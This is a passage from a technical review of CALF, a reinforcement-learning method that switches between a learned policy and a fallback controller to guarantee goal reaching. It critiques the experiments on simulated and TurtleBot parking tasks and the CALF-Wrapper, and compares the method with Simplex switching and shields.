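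Random disturbances can rule out ordinary convergence. Suppose the system is $x^+ = 0.5x + w$, with a random disturbance $w$ at every step, and the goal set is all states within 0.2 of zero. If $w$ never exceeds 0.1 in size, the distance to the goal set tends to zero from every starting state. If $w$ instead follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the state is outside the goal set about 8 per cent of the time in the long run. A larger goal set makes these excursions rarer but never stops them. The limit-point definition still holds because the state keeps returning to the goal set.

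In their 2022 framework, Yaremenko and colleagues assumed bounded disturbances and noted that a digital controller can at best bring the system into a neighbourhood of the target and keep it there. The 2024 CALF theorems describe the system only at the moments when the controller chooses an action, not between them.

Machines also change over time, as tyres wear, batteries run down and loads vary. A finite number of changes doesn't prevent convergence if the fallback policy still works after the last one, because the learned policy acts only finitely often and convergence depends only on how the path ends. Continual change can prevent it. Suppose a robot's fallback policy behaves like controller A from the earlier switching example when the robot is loaded, and like controller B when it is empty. The policy reaches the target if the load stays the same, but if the robot alternates between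 loaded and empty, the state can grow fourfold every two steps.

### Where the fallback policy comes from

Although CALF is model-free, designing its fallback policy takes knowledge of the system. Osinenko and colleagues took the simulated robot's parking controller from earlier work, with conditions on its three gains: $K_\rho > 0$, $K_\beta < 0$ and $K_\alpha > K_\rho$. The TurtleBot's gains of 0.2, −0.15 and 1.5 satisfy these conditions. But the underlying equations describe continuous motion, whereas the robot decides ten times a second, has a limited speed and slows down in one area. The theorem requires the controller to reach the target from every state, and neither CALF paper proves that it still does under these constraints.

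Yaremenko and colleagues divide earlier work into methods that need no prior knowledge but give no guarantees, and methods that give guarantees but need prior knowledge or special derivations. They think it unlikely that one algorithm can give guarantees without prior knowledge, because general problems of this kind are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. They place CALF among the methods with guarantees, but write that it avoids the limitations of those methods, including prior knowledge of a Lyapunov function and extra assumptions. CALF doesn't need a known Lyapunov function, but it does need a controller that reaches the goal from every state. This is a strong extra assumption, and a designer usually needs knowledge of the system to justify it.

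In the agent-design paper, Osinenko and colleagues concede that relying on such a fallback policy is a limitation. But they argue that finding one is usually not difficult, since control engineering offers many systematic techniques, and that the hard part is finding a policy with low cost. They built the fallback policies for their six test problems from energy-based and PID controllers. Their argument is convincing for pendulums, water tanks and wheeled robots, which engineers understand well. It is much weaker for a machine that nobody yet knows how to control, which is where an engineer might be most tempted to try reinforcement learning.

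Even where the reply works, the designer may not need CALF. Yaremenko and colleagues remarked in 2022 that a Lyapunov function can be found constructively once a controlled system is stable. A designer who has proved from a model that the fallback policy works may therefore be able to obtain a Lyapunov function for it and use that function to restrict the agent's actions directly, as Perkins and Barto did. CALF is still more practical, because the designer does not have to work out the function or use it to predict the effect of each action. A designer who trusts the fallback policy only because it has always worked can also use CALF, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as that experience.

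### What the theorems do not cover

Even when every assumption holds, the theorems guarantee only that the combined agent reaches its goal. The learned policy might not get there alone, since the combined agent may have relied entirely on the fallback policy.

The theorems also don't rule out accidents on the way to the goal. Malaniya and colleagues warn against reading their goal-reaching rates as rates of constraint violation. A robot that scratches a wall in every trial but then parks still has a goal-reaching rate of 100 per cent.

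The guarantee also doesn't limit the total penalty the agent accumulates on the way to the goal. On the TurtleBot, the penalty for crossing the middle of the slow zone totals about 270,000, roughly 60 times the squared-distance penalty for a direct drive at full speed, yet paths through the zone and around it both satisfy the theorem. The agent may also do worse than the fallback policy alone, for instance when the learned policy moves the robot from a clear path into the slow zone and the fallback policy has to drive it out again.

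The theorems do not guarantee that the agent learns anything. Osinenko and colleagues write that with a small enough threshold and loose enough size bounds, the constraints will not prevent the critic's weights from converging to their ideal values. The weights may still fail to converge for other reasons, such as too little data or an unsuitable network.

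## Experiments with learning under the guarantee

In three studies from 2024, CALF agents learned while a fallback policy could take over at any step. Two of the studies used the parking robot, and the third used six simulated control tasks. CALF had lower costs than standard learning algorithms in nearly every comparison, and in the two robot studies it reached the target in every episode. But none of the standard algorithms had access to a working controller during training, so the results don't show how much of CALF's advantage comes from its critic.

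### The simulated parking robot

Osinenko and colleagues trained CALF on the simulated parking task with 25 random seeds. They compared it with plain SARSA, SARSA-m, the fallback policy alone (which ignores the high-cost spot) and two predictive controllers that plan 10 or 15 steps ahead.

The 15-step controller had the lowest cost. CALF beat the 10-step controller from the start, whereas SARSA-m beat the 10-step controller only in the final episode. The 10-step controller is a modest baseline because it plans only one second ahead. The robot can travel at most 22 centimetres in that time, which is too little for the controller to plan past the high-cost bump, which extends about 30 centimetres in every direction.

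Plain SARSA never reached the target, and SARSA-m, which has no fallback policy, reached it in some runs. CALF reached it in every episode and had a lower cost than the fallback policy. CALF always steered around the high-cost spot in its best episodes, while SARSA-m did so in only some of its best episodes. This shows that CALF can avoid the spot, but not how often it did so in its other episodes.

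The cost measure also favours an agent that always reaches the target. A robot that never leaves its starting pose accumulates a cost of only about 670 in 30 seconds, so Osinenko and colleagues add 2,000 to the cost of any episode in which the robot misses the target. The squared distance on a direct drive at full speed adds up to about 44, so the penalty for one miss equals the cost of about 45 such drives. CALF never incurred this penalty, because the fallback policy could always bring the robot to the target. Its lower costs therefore do not show that its learned policy was better than SARSA-m's.

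### Six control tasks

*An approach to improve agent learning via guaranteeing goal reaching* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the agent-design paper, tests CALF on a wider range of problems. The agent has to swing up a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, fill two connected tanks to 40 per cent, park a three-wheeled robot, land a spacecraft and drive an "omnibot" (a point that can move in any direction) to the origin. Episodes last between 5 and 80 seconds. The paper compares CALF with the standard algorithms PPO, REINFORCE, vanilla policy gradient (VPG) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

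The table shows the median cost each agent saved per episode after training, compared with the fallback policy. A negative number means that the agent did worse than the fallback policy.

| Task | CALF | PPO | VPG | DDPG | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 56.0 | 51.2 | −219.1 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| Cart and pole | 111.9 | 102.9 | −809.9 | −2,036.7 | −514.8 |
| Two tanks | 55.0 | −79.6 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 51.0 |
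| Three-wheeled robot | 196.2 | −69.7 | 194.2 | −780.3 | 97.4 |
| Omnibot | 1,271.1 | 597.7 | 1,213.7 | 1,239.9 | 1,010.5 |
| Lunar lander | 6.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 | −131.0 | −5.6 |

CALF saved the most on every task except the lunar lander, where VPG saved almost seven times as much. CALF also never did worse than the fallback policy, whereas every comparator did worse than the fallback on at least two of the six tasks. But CALF's lead over the best comparator is often small. On the three-wheeled robot it saved only 1 per cent more than VPG, and without the spread across seeds we can't tell whether such a lead would hold if the experiment were repeated.

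The differences in learning speed are much larger. On the cart-and-pole task, CALF needed a median of at most 10,000 steps, or fewer than seven episodes, while PPO needed 300,000 to 400,000. PPO took 90,000 to 100,000 steps on the pendulum and about 500,000 on the lunar lander.

Osinenko and colleagues later revised the study, using ten seeds and adding SAC and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG). CALF's learning curves now cover roughly 20,000 to 40,000 steps, depending on the task. Most of the other algorithms' curves cover 100,000 to a million steps, although SAC's cover only about 40,000 on the tanks and the pendulum.

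The revised curves also show how high the cost can get early in training without a fallback policy. On the omnibot, the fallback policy's cost is about 200,000 per episode. CALF's cost starts near that level and roughly halves, while the costs of SAC and TD3 reach about 10 million or more during training. The fallback policy clearly prevents very bad episodes. But it is easy to improve on, because it moves the omnibot towards the origin at a speed of 0.5 times the distance. Changing that factor to 1 would also halve the cost, without any learning.

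### Settings that affect the speed comparison

Some of the comparators' settings rule out fast learning. TD3 collects 25,000 steps of data before it starts to learn, which is more than CALF's entire training on the tanks or the three-wheeled robot. On that robot, PPO updates its networks once every ten episodes, or 5,000 steps. It would therefore complete four rounds of updates in the 20,000 steps that CALF's curve covers, while CALF tries to update its critic at every step.

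The agents also optimize slightly different objectives. CALF uses no discounting in the revised study, but TD3 uses a discount factor of 0.99. At 100 decisions per second, TD3 therefore gives a cost one second ahead 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate cost, although the study compares agents by their total cost over the whole episode.

CALF's settings raise the question of what improves from one episode to the next. According to Osinenko and colleagues, its performance depends mainly on the range of starting probabilities for random acceptance and on whether the agent carries its stored critic weights into the next episode. They set the range separately for each task and changed the starting probability in fixed increments from episode to episode. They carried the weights over only for the lunar lander task.

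On the other five tasks, the acceptance probability may therefore be the only thing that changes between episodes. The critic trains on batches of only 2 to 32 transitions, so it might learn something useful within a single episode. If it does start afresh each time, the falling cost curves show a gradual shift from the fallback policy to a policy learned within each episode, rather than knowledge accumulating over many episodes.

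Pretraining complicates the comparison further. In the first version of the study, Osinenko and colleagues tried to pretrain each comparator until it matched the fallback policy's cost. Their main plot shows only the comparators that succeeded, and only from that point on, but it shows all of CALF's training. Leaving out the comparators' high-cost early episodes makes them look better. It also means the plot can show how agents improve on the fallback policy's cost, but not how long they need when they start untrained.

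Osinenko and colleagues count it as an advantage that CALF needed no pretraining. However, CALF received a finished controller, and a count of training steps excludes the work of designing one.

### The TurtleBot

Yaremenko and colleagues trained CALF, PPO and SARSA-m with 20 seeds for at least 40 episodes of 50 seconds each. CALF reached the target in every episode, SARSA-m in about half and PPO in at most 30 per cent. The paper does not specify how close an agent must get to the single target pose to count as reaching it. In the cost curves, CALF does better than PPO and SARSA-m and comes close to a predictive controller.

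The curves show the median of the best 25 per cent of episodes. If these are chosen from the 20 runs at each stage of training, each curve shows the third-best run. This probably inflates PPO's results more than CALF's, because an agent that misses the target 70 per cent of the time can still succeed in all of its best 25 per cent. The finding that PPO and SARSA-m eventually beat the fallback policy therefore applies only to their best episodes.

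Yaremenko and colleagues pretrained PPO and SARSA-m until their costs roughly matched the fallback policy's, and they conclude that all three learning agents had equal head starts. But an agent can match that cost without knowing how to park, because the cost formula in this study, unlike the one in the earlier simulation, has no penalty for missing the target. A robot that stands still at the start for the whole episode has a cost of only 100,000. If the fallback policy drives straight through the middle of the slow zone, the zone alone adds about 270,000 to its cost.

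The same numbers show that the fallback policy is easy to beat. A designer who knows where the slow zone is could send the robot to the corner at $(0, -1)$ first and then let the fallback controller park it. The robot would pass half a metre from the centre of the zone, and the trip's cost, ignoring the heading, would be about 9,000. A fallback policy with this waypoint would have been a more informative baseline.

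PPO also trained for only 40 episodes, or 20,000 steps, about a fifth of what it needed on the pendulum in the six-task study. All three learning agents used a discount factor of 0.9, so a cost three seconds ahead has only 4 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Such a short horizon can make it hard to learn a trip that takes at least six seconds. This matters less for CALF, because the fallback policy can finish the trip even if the learned policy can't.

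In the physical tests, Yaremenko and colleagues reproduced each algorithm's best episode on a TurtleBot3. These runs show that a real robot can follow the selected paths. They do not test CALF's guarantee during early training on hardware, where failed episodes do the most harm and the guarantee would be most useful.

### Choosing actions without a model

The published descriptions also leave open how CALF chose its actions in two of the three studies. In the first version of the six-task study, the agent picks the action $a$ that minimises

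$$c(s_t, a) + \gamma \hat V^w(s_{t+1}).$$

None of the six cost functions depends on the action, so the first term is the same for every action and only the critic's value at the next state can differ. The agent therefore needs a model to compare actions, so it is not model-free by the definition in the first CALF paper.

The TurtleBot study has a similar problem, because the formula for its linear critic does not contain the action. Such a critic assigns the same value to every action in a given state, so the algorithm cannot choose an action by looking for the lowest value. The agent must have used something else as well, such as a prediction of the next state or a separate actor.

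If CALF used the simulator's equations for its predictions, part of its speed relative to PPO and the other model-free algorithms came from those equations rather than from the Lyapunov conditions or the guarantee. An agent that can predict even one step ahead can compute which way a command will move the robot before trying it, whereas PPO has to learn this by trial.

### Reaching the goal and learning faster

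The experiments give good evidence that CALF reaches the goal in every episode of the parking task. The TurtleBot study alone covers at least 800 CALF episodes, all of which reached the goal. Episodes in the same run are not independent, so it is safer to count runs. All 20 runs were free of failures, which at 95 per cent confidence is compatible with a failure somewhere in up to 14 per cent of runs. The theorem sets no deadline for reaching the goal, so it does not already imply this result. But the result is weak evidence about the critic, because a fallback policy that parks reliably would produce the same result under many other switching rules.

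The other claim is that the guarantee speeds up learning. Osinenko and colleagues conclude from the simulated robot that stability during training is "beneficial for episode-to-episode learning". This is plausible because an agent without the guarantee, such as plain SARSA, may never complete a trip to the goal. But CALF's costs would be lower in early episodes even if it learned nothing, because the fallback policy, a working controller, chooses many of its actions. Neither robot study reports how many steps the fallback policy controlled or how well the learned policy performed without it.

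SARSA-m comes closest to isolating one component of CALF. Yaremenko and colleagues include it to check whether the critic benefits from the fallback policy's knowledge. But SARSA-m has no fallback policy, so it also lacks the guarantee, the successful trips in the training data and the controller that limits the harm from bad actions. Any of these differences could explain its lower performance. In the TurtleBot study, SARSA-m also differed from CALF in its upper size bound, which was half as large.

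No agent in these studies keeps the fallback policy but replaces the critic test with something simpler. Malaniya and colleagues' later experiment with a noisy critic is a partial version of this comparison, but it used policies that had finished training, so it can't show whether the critic test helps an agent learn.

### A control for the critic's contribution

A better experiment would give several agents the same fallback policy, learned policy, training method and seeds, and vary only the rule for switching between the two policies. The following rules would separate the main explanations:

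| Switching rule | What a comparison with CALF would show |
|---|---|
| A schedule recorded from another CALF run | Whether it matters in which states the learned policy acts |
| A critic that satisfies CALF's constraints but ignores cost data | Whether the critic's knowledge of costs improves switching |
| The same number of learned actions, at random times | Whether the timing of switches matters at all |

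The recorded schedule makes both agents take learned actions at the same steps, but in the new run those steps no longer depend on the robot's situation. If the agent in that run still learned as fast as CALF, the critic test would add nothing to the speed of learning.

CALF uses its critic both to choose actions and to decide when to switch, so making its only critic uninformed would also spoil the learned policy. Each agent should therefore choose actions with a normally trained critic and use a separate one for switching. The uninformed switching critic would adjust its weights just enough to meet the size bounds and the decrease condition, without using any costs.

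Another comparison could show whether the data alone explain CALF's faster learning. SAC can learn from transitions that another policy produced, so a researcher could fill its replay buffer with runs of the fallback policy before training. If SAC then learned as fast as CALF, the speed would come from seeing successful runs and not from a guarantee during training.

An agent can have a low total cost during training because it has learned well or because the fallback policy chose most of its actions. Researchers should therefore also run the learned policy alone at regular intervals and record its cost and how often it reaches the goal within the time limit. They should report these results alongside the share of training steps on which the fallback policy acted.

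No independent replication of the three studies seems to have appeared by late 2026. In follow-up work by members of the same group, Malaniya and colleagues compare their method with the trained policy, the fallback policy and constrained reinforcement learning. These comparisons involve no learning during operation, so they do not replicate the earlier results. The code for all three studies is public, so replication should be feasible. For the six-task study, a single command trains a chosen agent on a chosen task with ten seeds in several hours.

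## Applying the switching rule to a trained policy

The studies so far tested CALF on agents that were still learning. CALF-Wrapper applies the switching rule to a policy that has finished training. Malaniya and colleagues published a first version in May 2025 and a much longer one in November 2026. The learned policy and its critic no longer change, and at each step the wrapper uses a single evaluation of the critic to help decide which policy acts.

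### The rule

The designer supplies the learned policy, its critic $\hat V$, a fallback policy, the decrease threshold $\nu$ and a schedule of acceptance probabilities $\rho_t$ with a finite sum over time. The stored value $\hat V^\dagger$ starts as the critic's value at the starting state. At each step, the wrapper goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the state $s_t$ is in the goal set, the fallback policy acts.
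2. If $\hat V(s_t) \le \hat V^\dagger - \nu$, the learned policy acts and $\hat V(s_t)$ becomes the stored value.
3. With probability $\rho_t$, the learned policy acts and the stored value stays the same.
4. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

The 2025 version lacked the first line, so a late success could make a parked robot start moving again. The 2026 version includes the line and lets the designer extend it to a larger region around the goal or turn it off.

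The table shows a run with $\nu = 0.5$ and no random acceptance.

| Step | Critic's value | Highest value that passes | Policy that acts | Stored value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.5 | fallback | 10 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 9.5 | fallback | 10 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 9.5 | learned | 9.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 8.9 | fallback | 9.4 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.9 | fallback | 9.4 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 8.9 | learned | 8.8 |

The stored value is the lowest critic value seen so far, accurate to within $\nu$. After the bad learned action at step 2, returning the critic's value to 9.4 is not enough, and the fallback policy has to bring it down to 8.9, which is lower than any earlier value.

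### Moving the guarantee from training to deployment

Designers can add the wrapper to many trained policies because standard algorithms already produce a critic. PPO learns a state value, and TD3 learns Q-functions, which give a state value when evaluated at the learned policy's own action. The wrapper solves no optimisation problem at run time, and Malaniya and colleagues measured less than 0.3 milliseconds per decision on a graphics card. With PPO's critic, the most cautious setting was slightly faster than the learned policy alone, because the wrapper runs the policy's network only when that policy is going to act.

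Freezing the critic also makes the test stricter, because the agent can no longer pass it by refitting the critic to give lower values. Since nothing changes between runs, a designer can measure how the combination behaves before deploying it.

If the switching rule is applied only after training, the guarantee no longer covers training, which was the original reason for CALF. The agent learns without a fallback policy and may repeatedly miss its target, so it should be trained in a simulator. If the real machine differs from the simulated one, the critic stays wrong. The system still reaches its goal if the fallback policy does, but a misleading critic can reduce the total reward it collects on the way.

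Another problem is that the critic estimates the cost of following only the learned policy, while the wrapper repeatedly switches to the fallback policy. Even an exact value function of the learned policy may rise while the fallback policy acts.

### Why the critic needs a floor

Like CALF, the wrapper inherits the fallback policy's goal-reaching property, provided that the critic has a lower bound.

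An ordinary neural network may have no such bound, because its last layer usually computes a weighted sum, which can keep falling as the inputs grow. Suppose a critic was trained only on data from within 10 metres of the goal, outputs 10 at the eastern edge of that area, and falls by 1 for every metre further east. A learned policy that drives east from that edge at a metre per step then passes the test at every step and never comes back.

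Malaniya and colleagues therefore clip the critic, replacing $\hat V(s)$ with the larger of $\hat V(s)$ and a fixed floor, the lowest total cost that the task allows. This total is at least $c_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and each step costs at least $c_{\min}$. In the example, a floor of zero stops the drive east after ten successes. The wrapper clips the critic only when it applies the test, so clipping does not affect training.

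Clipping does not correct a bad critic. If the critic wrongly gives one poor state a value at or below the floor, the stored value drops to the floor and no later state can pass the test. The learned policy can then act only when its action is accepted at random.

### Bounds on distance and time

The second theorem, whose arrival bound came up earlier, gives numbers under stronger assumptions. In particular, the critic's values must confine the learned policy to a bounded region, and random acceptance must be off wherever the critic's value is higher than at the start. The bounds use these quantities:

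| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Greatest possible distance from the goal at the start, wherever the learned policy may act, and one step after it has acted | 10 m |
| $N$ | Greatest possible number of critic successes, which is the range of critic values in that region divided by $\nu$ | 19 |
| $C$ | $1 + N$ plus the sum of the acceptance probabilities, which bounds the expected number of fallback stretches | 120 |
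| $P(t)$ | Probability of no random acceptance from step $t$ onwards | at least 99.5% for $t = 1{,}000$ |
| $\beta(\delta, \ell)$ | Bound on the expected distance after $\ell$ fallback steps in a row | $10 \times 0.9^\ell$ m |

We add random acceptance to the earlier example, with probability $0.99^t$. These probabilities sum to 100, which raises the bound on the expected distance, $\delta + C\beta(\delta, 0)$, from 210 to 1,210 metres.

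For the hitting time $T_{\text{hit}}$ at a tolerance $d^*$, the theorem gives

$$P\big(T_{\text{hit}} \le (N + t + 1)\,\ell\big) \ge P(t) - C\,\frac{\beta(\delta, \ell)}{d^*}.$$

If no random acceptance occurs from step $t$ onwards, some fallback stretch within this time lasts at least $\ell$ steps. By Markov's inequality, a stretch of that length leaves the system outside the tolerance with probability at most $\beta(\delta,\ell)/d^*$. There are at most $C$ stretches on average.

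To settle, the system also has to stay within the tolerance. The wrapper must therefore use the fallback policy everywhere within $d^*$ of the goal, and the values of $\beta(d^*, k)$ must have a finite sum over time. The proof first brings the system within a smaller radius $r$ and then bounds the chance that it ever drifts back out to $d^*$:

$$P\big(T_{\text{set}} \le (N + t + 1)\,\ell\big) \ge P(t) - C\left[\frac{\beta(\delta, \ell)}{r} + \frac{1}{d^*}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\beta(r, k)\right].$$

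The sum is $10r$, with $r$ in metres, so at a tolerance of 10 centimetres the chance of drifting out contributes $120 \times 100r$. To keep this near 1 per cent, $r$ must be about a thousandth of a millimetre. With $t = 1{,}000$ and $\ell = 231$, the right-hand side is just over 95 per cent, and the deadline is $1{,}020 \times 231 = 235{,}620$ steps, or about six and a half hours at ten decisions per second. The fallback policy alone would settle within 94 steps with the same probability, so the bound is useful mainly as proof that some deadline exists.

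By default, the published program uses the same acceptance probability in every state, which violates the assumption that random acceptance is off in certain states. In three of the four test tasks, the wrapper forces the fallback policy only inside the goal set, with no margin around it, so the settling bound does not apply in those tasks either.

### Four simulated tasks

The 2026 tests cover a pendulum, a cart that has to swing up a pole, an underwater vehicle and a treasure-collecting robot. The vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface, and its fallback policy steers it straight there through a contaminated zone that adds 5 to the cost of each step. The robot receives a one-off cost of −50 if it catches a moving treasure, which its fallback policy ignores.

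Malaniya and colleagues trained the policies with PPO on the first two tasks and TD3 on the others. From each training run they took a poorly trained, a half-trained and a well-trained policy, each with the critic saved at the same moment. They ran every combination 100 times and counted a trial as successful if the system was in the goal set at the end.

The experiments covered six settings, which differ in how long random acceptance lasts. Random acceptance alone would let the learned policy act in 0, 10, 35, 50, 70 or 95 per cent of the steps in a trial. The 0 per cent setting is called "Conservative", the 10 per cent setting "Guarded" and the 95 per cent setting "Almost Open".

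For comparison, other agents were trained with PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian, which are designed to minimise cost while keeping the probability of missing the goal at or below 5 per cent. These algorithms add a penalty for each miss and raise it whenever the estimated failure rate exceeds that limit.

The table gives the average cost for the well-trained policies on three tasks, with the percentage of successful trials in brackets.

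| Controller | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy alone | 373 (100) | 763 (100) | 660 (100) |
| Learned policy alone | 341 (77) | 625 (92) | 539 (100) |
| Conservative | 215 (100) | 665 (100) | 560 (100) |
| Guarded | 203 (100) | 481 (100) | 498 (100) |
| Almost Open | 306 (84) | 518 (99) | 537 (100) |
| Constrained learning | 274 (100) | 557 (100) | 577 (100) |

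Guarded had a lower average cost than either of its two policies on all three tasks, though its difference from the learned policy on the cart and pole was not statistically significant. Across all four tasks and six settings, the wrapper had a significantly lower cost than the fallback policy in 23 of 24 comparisons, and than both policies in nine.

On the treasure task, the fallback policy's average cost was 30 and Guarded's was −33, so Guarded must have caught the treasure in at least two trials out of three. Catching the treasure has a large negative cost, so the cost still to come rises by about 50 after a catch. An accurate critic then fails the test for the rest of the trial, and the fallback policy takes over. This does no harm here, because the fallback policy drives to the goal. The task does not test whether the robot would stay at the goal, because the robot moves at a constant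 speed and cannot stop, and each trial ends when it arrives.

Conservative and Guarded succeeded in every trial, even with poorly trained policies, but sometimes at a high cost. With the poorly trained policy for the underwater vehicle, Guarded's average cost was 1,889, almost three times the fallback policy's. Of the 24 comparisons with poorly trained policies, the wrapper's cost was significantly lower than the fallback policy's in one and significantly higher in 15. A designer who can't tell whether a learned policy is good may therefore do better to use the fallback policy alone.

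Constrained learning took longer to become reliable. Its poorly trained agents reached the goal in 0, 97, 1 and 79 per cent of trials on the four tasks, and its well-trained agents in 99 or 100 per cent. Guarded had a lower cost than the well-trained agents on every task. But the constrained agents had to learn how to reach the goal, whereas the wrapper started with a controller that could already do so. Each constrained agent also ends up as a single network that needs no fallback policy.

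All of these figures describe variation between starting states. The networks for each task come from one training run, so the tests don't measure how much retraining the networks would change the results. Malaniya and colleagues have not yet tested the wrapper on hardware.

### What the critic contributes after training

With an infinite threshold and no random acceptance, the learned policy never acts. Malaniya and colleagues use this setting as an ablation and compare it with Conservative, where the learned policy can act only when the critic test succeeds. On the pendulum, the learned policy chose 12 per cent of the actions under Conservative, and the average cost fell from 373 to 215.

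This comparison shows that the learned actions helped, but not that the critic chose good moments for them, because these tests also lack a control with random timing. The cart and pole results suggest that the critic's timing may matter little there. Conservative did not have a significantly lower cost than the fallback policy, but adding a little random acceptance, concentrated at the start of the trial, cut the average cost from 665 to 481.

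The earlier test with a noisy critic gives some evidence that the critic's information matters. At the highest noise level, the underwater vehicle's cost was practically the same as under the fallback policy alone, so the wrapper had lost its advantage. The running best explains much of this. After 100 noisy readings, the lowest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, which for the vehicle is 20 units of cost. The true value then has to fall by that much more before the learned policy can act again.

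The pendulum's cost hardly changed, but the noise there was small. With $\nu = 0.0155$, even $200\nu$ was only about 3, while the total cost of a trial was more than 200.

Malaniya and colleagues recommend setting the threshold $\nu$ to the difference between the highest and lowest step cost inside the goal set, so that small variations near the goal do not switch control to the learned policy. They tested values from a sixteenth to 1,024 times the recommended one. For the vehicle and the treasure robot, costs stayed close to their minimum until $\nu$ was about 16 times the recommended value. The pendulum did slightly better with larger thresholds, up to about 256 times the recommended value, while the cart and pole tended to do worse as the threshold grew. The system reached its goal in every trial at every threshold, including an infinite one.

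### Near-full trust in the learned policy

The theorem holds for any acceptance schedule with a finite sum, so a designer could set the probability to 1 for the first million steps and to 0 afterwards. Outside the goal set, a run of 1,000 steps would then be identical to one with the learned policy alone.

Almost Open comes close to this. Its acceptance probability is still 90 per cent at the end of a 1,000-step trial. The chance that no random acceptances remain reaches 95 per cent only after about 117,000 steps. For the treasure robot, that is more than an hour and a half, while its trials last 50 seconds.

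The wrapper then offers little protection when the learned policy is bad. With the half-trained underwater vehicle, Almost Open reached the goal in 2 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent for the learned policy alone and 100 per cent for the fallback policy. The 2025 tests showed the same pattern on the pendulum and the cart and pole. In their most permissive setting, acceptance started at 95 per cent and hardly fell within a trial. The system sometimes missed the goal in this setting until the learned policy was well trained.

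When the learned policy is good, how often the fallback policy acts depends more on the rule that forces its use near the goal than on the fading schedule. For the well-trained underwater vehicle, the fallback policy chose 79 per cent of the actions even under Almost Open, mostly because the vehicle had reached the region where the wrapper always uses the fallback. All of the 2026 tests keep this rule on, so its effect on cost and success is unknown.

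### Multi-CALF

Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-CALF*, use two critics, one for the learned policy and one for the policy with the guarantee. Each critic has its own stored value. Written for costs, the score of a policy is

$$\frac{\hat V(s_t) - \hat V^\dagger}{\hat V^\dagger}.$$

If the learned policy has the higher score, it acts with probability $\rho_t$. In all other cases the guaranteed policy acts. Dividing by the stored value is meant to make critics with different scales comparable.

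This works only if the critics' values are negative, as they are when the agent collects rewards. With positive costs, the comparison is reversed. For example, if the learned policy's critic falls from 100 to 90 and the other falls from 100 to 95, the scores are −0.1 and −0.05, so the rule rejects the learned policy even though its value has improved more.

The guarantee holds even when the critics' scores are wrong, because it does not depend on them. The learned policy acts only when it is randomly accepted, and the acceptance probabilities have a finite sum, so the proof would still hold if a coin toss replaced the comparison of scores.

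Malaniya and colleagues tested the method on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward as fast as possible. They used TD3 for the learned policy and PPO in place of the policy with a guarantee. The average reward was 1,632 for TD3, 1,684 for PPO and 1,719 for the combination, with a standard deviation of 54. With their settings, TD3 controlled at most 80 of the 1,000 steps on average. The gain over PPO is smaller than the standard deviation. The experiment also does not test goal reaching, because the task has no goal set and nobody has proved that the PPO policy reaches one.

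### Simplex switching and shields

Engineers have long paired an untrusted controller with a trusted one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts of the best-known scheme, Simplex: a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller without guarantees, and a monitor that chooses between them. CALF-Wrapper has the same parts, but its monitor uses a different criterion to choose.

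A Simplex monitor checks whether the safe controller could still recover the system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of the machine to compute the region of states from which it can, and the monitor switches to the safe controller before the system leaves that region. The monitor interferes too early if the computed region is too small, and may switch too late if it is too large. The paper's method divides the analysis into many small cases to certify a larger region, and the monitor takes 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average.

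CALF-Wrapper doesn't check whether the fallback policy can recover from the current state, because its theorem assumes that the fallback policy works from every state. A learned policy can therefore tip a pole too far for the fallback policy to recover it, whereas a Simplex monitor would switch beforehand. But a Simplex monitor won't switch if a robot circles its parking spot forever inside the certified region, while CALF-Wrapper eventually ends the circling. A designer with a model of the system could use both, with the Simplex monitor keeping the system in states where the fallback policy works.

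Shields differ from CALF-Wrapper in a similar way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a formal rule that "something bad should never happen" and use a coarse model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could break it. During training and afterwards, the shield either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe action the agent has chosen. For example, a shield that keeps a car from going over a cliff has to make it brake long before the edge.

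A violation of a safety rule shows up after finitely many steps, but failure to reach a goal does not, because a robot that has not parked yet might still park later. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives this as one reason shields for already trained policies have mostly dealt with safety. A shield can keep an agent out of dead ends, but according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), it cannot by itself force the agent to visit the goal. CALF-Wrapper avoids the problem by limiting how often the learned policy can act, so it does not have to determine whether the robot is still on its way.

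Random environments are difficult for shields too. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard shields, which check each action separately, do not keep the probability of an accident over a whole run below the stated limit. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken. In the earlier trap example, each return to state A likewise adds only a 10 per cent risk, and CALF's test does not track the total.

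## Removing the fallback policy

CALF-Wrapper needs its fallback policy for as long as the machine runs. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid this. Bolychev and colleagues train with a fallback policy and gradually withdraw it. The trained network runs on its own, but the fallback policy's guarantee no longer applies to it. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) uses no fallback policy at any stage, but the method requires the system's equations, so it is not model-free.

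### Handing over control during training

In the method of Bolychev and colleagues, both policies propose an action at every step. The learned policy's proposal $a_t$ goes ahead if

$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) \le \hat Q^\dagger - \nu \quad \text{or} \quad U_t \le p\,\lambda^k,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps since the episode began and $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. The stored value $\hat Q^\dagger$ starts each episode at infinity, so the learned policy always takes the first action.

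The original CALF algorithm constrains the critic's weights, whereas this method changes only which action the machine executes. A standard algorithm such as TD3 or SAC trains the critic and the learned policy as usual, using the transitions that both policies produce.

The schedule controls the expected number of random acceptances in an episode of $T$ steps,

$$\chi = p \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \lambda^k.$$

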